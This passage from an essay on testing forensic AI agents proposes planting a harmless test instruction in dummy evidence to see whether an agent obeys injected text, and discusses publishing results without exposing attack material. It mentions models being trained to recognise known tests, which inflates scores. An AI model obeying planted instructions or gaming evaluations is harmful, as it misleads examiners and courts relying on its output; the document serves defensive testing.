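Breitinger and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a much smaller check that a laboratory could run itself. Before the agent processes any evidence, the examiner gives it material containing a harmless test instruction and sees whether the agent follows it. This tests the whole set-up, including the model, the application that runs it, the prompt and any extra MCP servers. Repeating the check regularly could reveal that an update or a newly attached server has made the set-up vulnerable.

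In this check, the laboratory tests its own system with text whose contents it already knows, whereas a detector such as DataSentinel looks for instructions in a particular piece of text. The laboratory should use a separate dummy case, so that the test instruction never gets mixed up with real evidence, and keep the result with the case records.

If the agent obeys the test instruction, the examiner knows that the set-up is unsafe and can change it before starting. The examiner learns much less if the agent ignores the instruction, because it may still follow a different one. A vendor could also train its model to recognise a test that every laboratory uses, so the instruction would have to change periodically. A second dummy item could contain a false claim that another file contradicts, to check whether the agent reports the conflict.

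### Sharing tests without publishing attacks

A public collection of planted text would help researchers repeat a test, but suspects could copy from it, much as others copied the comment in FRUITSHELL. Developers could also train their models on it, which would inflate later scores. A program for testing agents would therefore have to be more selective about what it publishes than CFTT, which releases its support software along with its reports.

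The TAIRC essay recommends keeping separate records. The public report describes the system and its version, the kinds of attack, the scoring rules, the results on ordinary tasks, the failures, and whether anyone has fixed them. A restricted record holds the exact planted text and full transcripts, for people responsible for repairing or independently checking the system. The vendor may need a third package with just enough detail to reproduce the fault.

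The essay acknowledges that secrecy has a drawback. A vendor could cite security to hide embarrassing results, and a defendant would have no way to challenge a claim that the agent had passed. The essay therefore calls for the public report to disclose every consequential failure and for independent reviewers to have a credible way to inspect the restricted record. For a forensic agent, those reviewers should include experts working for the defence.

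Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the restricted files before testing begins. DiagChain provides a list of hashes that identifies its exact inputs. A reviewer who later gets access to the files can recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody has replaced a difficult image with an easier one. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the planted text, provided each one covers a whole disk image and not a short phrase that someone could guess.

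The organisers could publish the clean images, the scoring software and the programs that generate the scenarios, and give the altered images only to approved laboratories. NIST already runs federated testing, in which it distributes common test methods and laboratories share their reports. Several laboratories could use it to run the same restricted tests on their own set-ups, including local models that a central tester would not think to try. Each additional laboratory makes a leak more likely, so the organisers would need to replace the altered images periodically and keep a few in reserve to link old scores to new ones.
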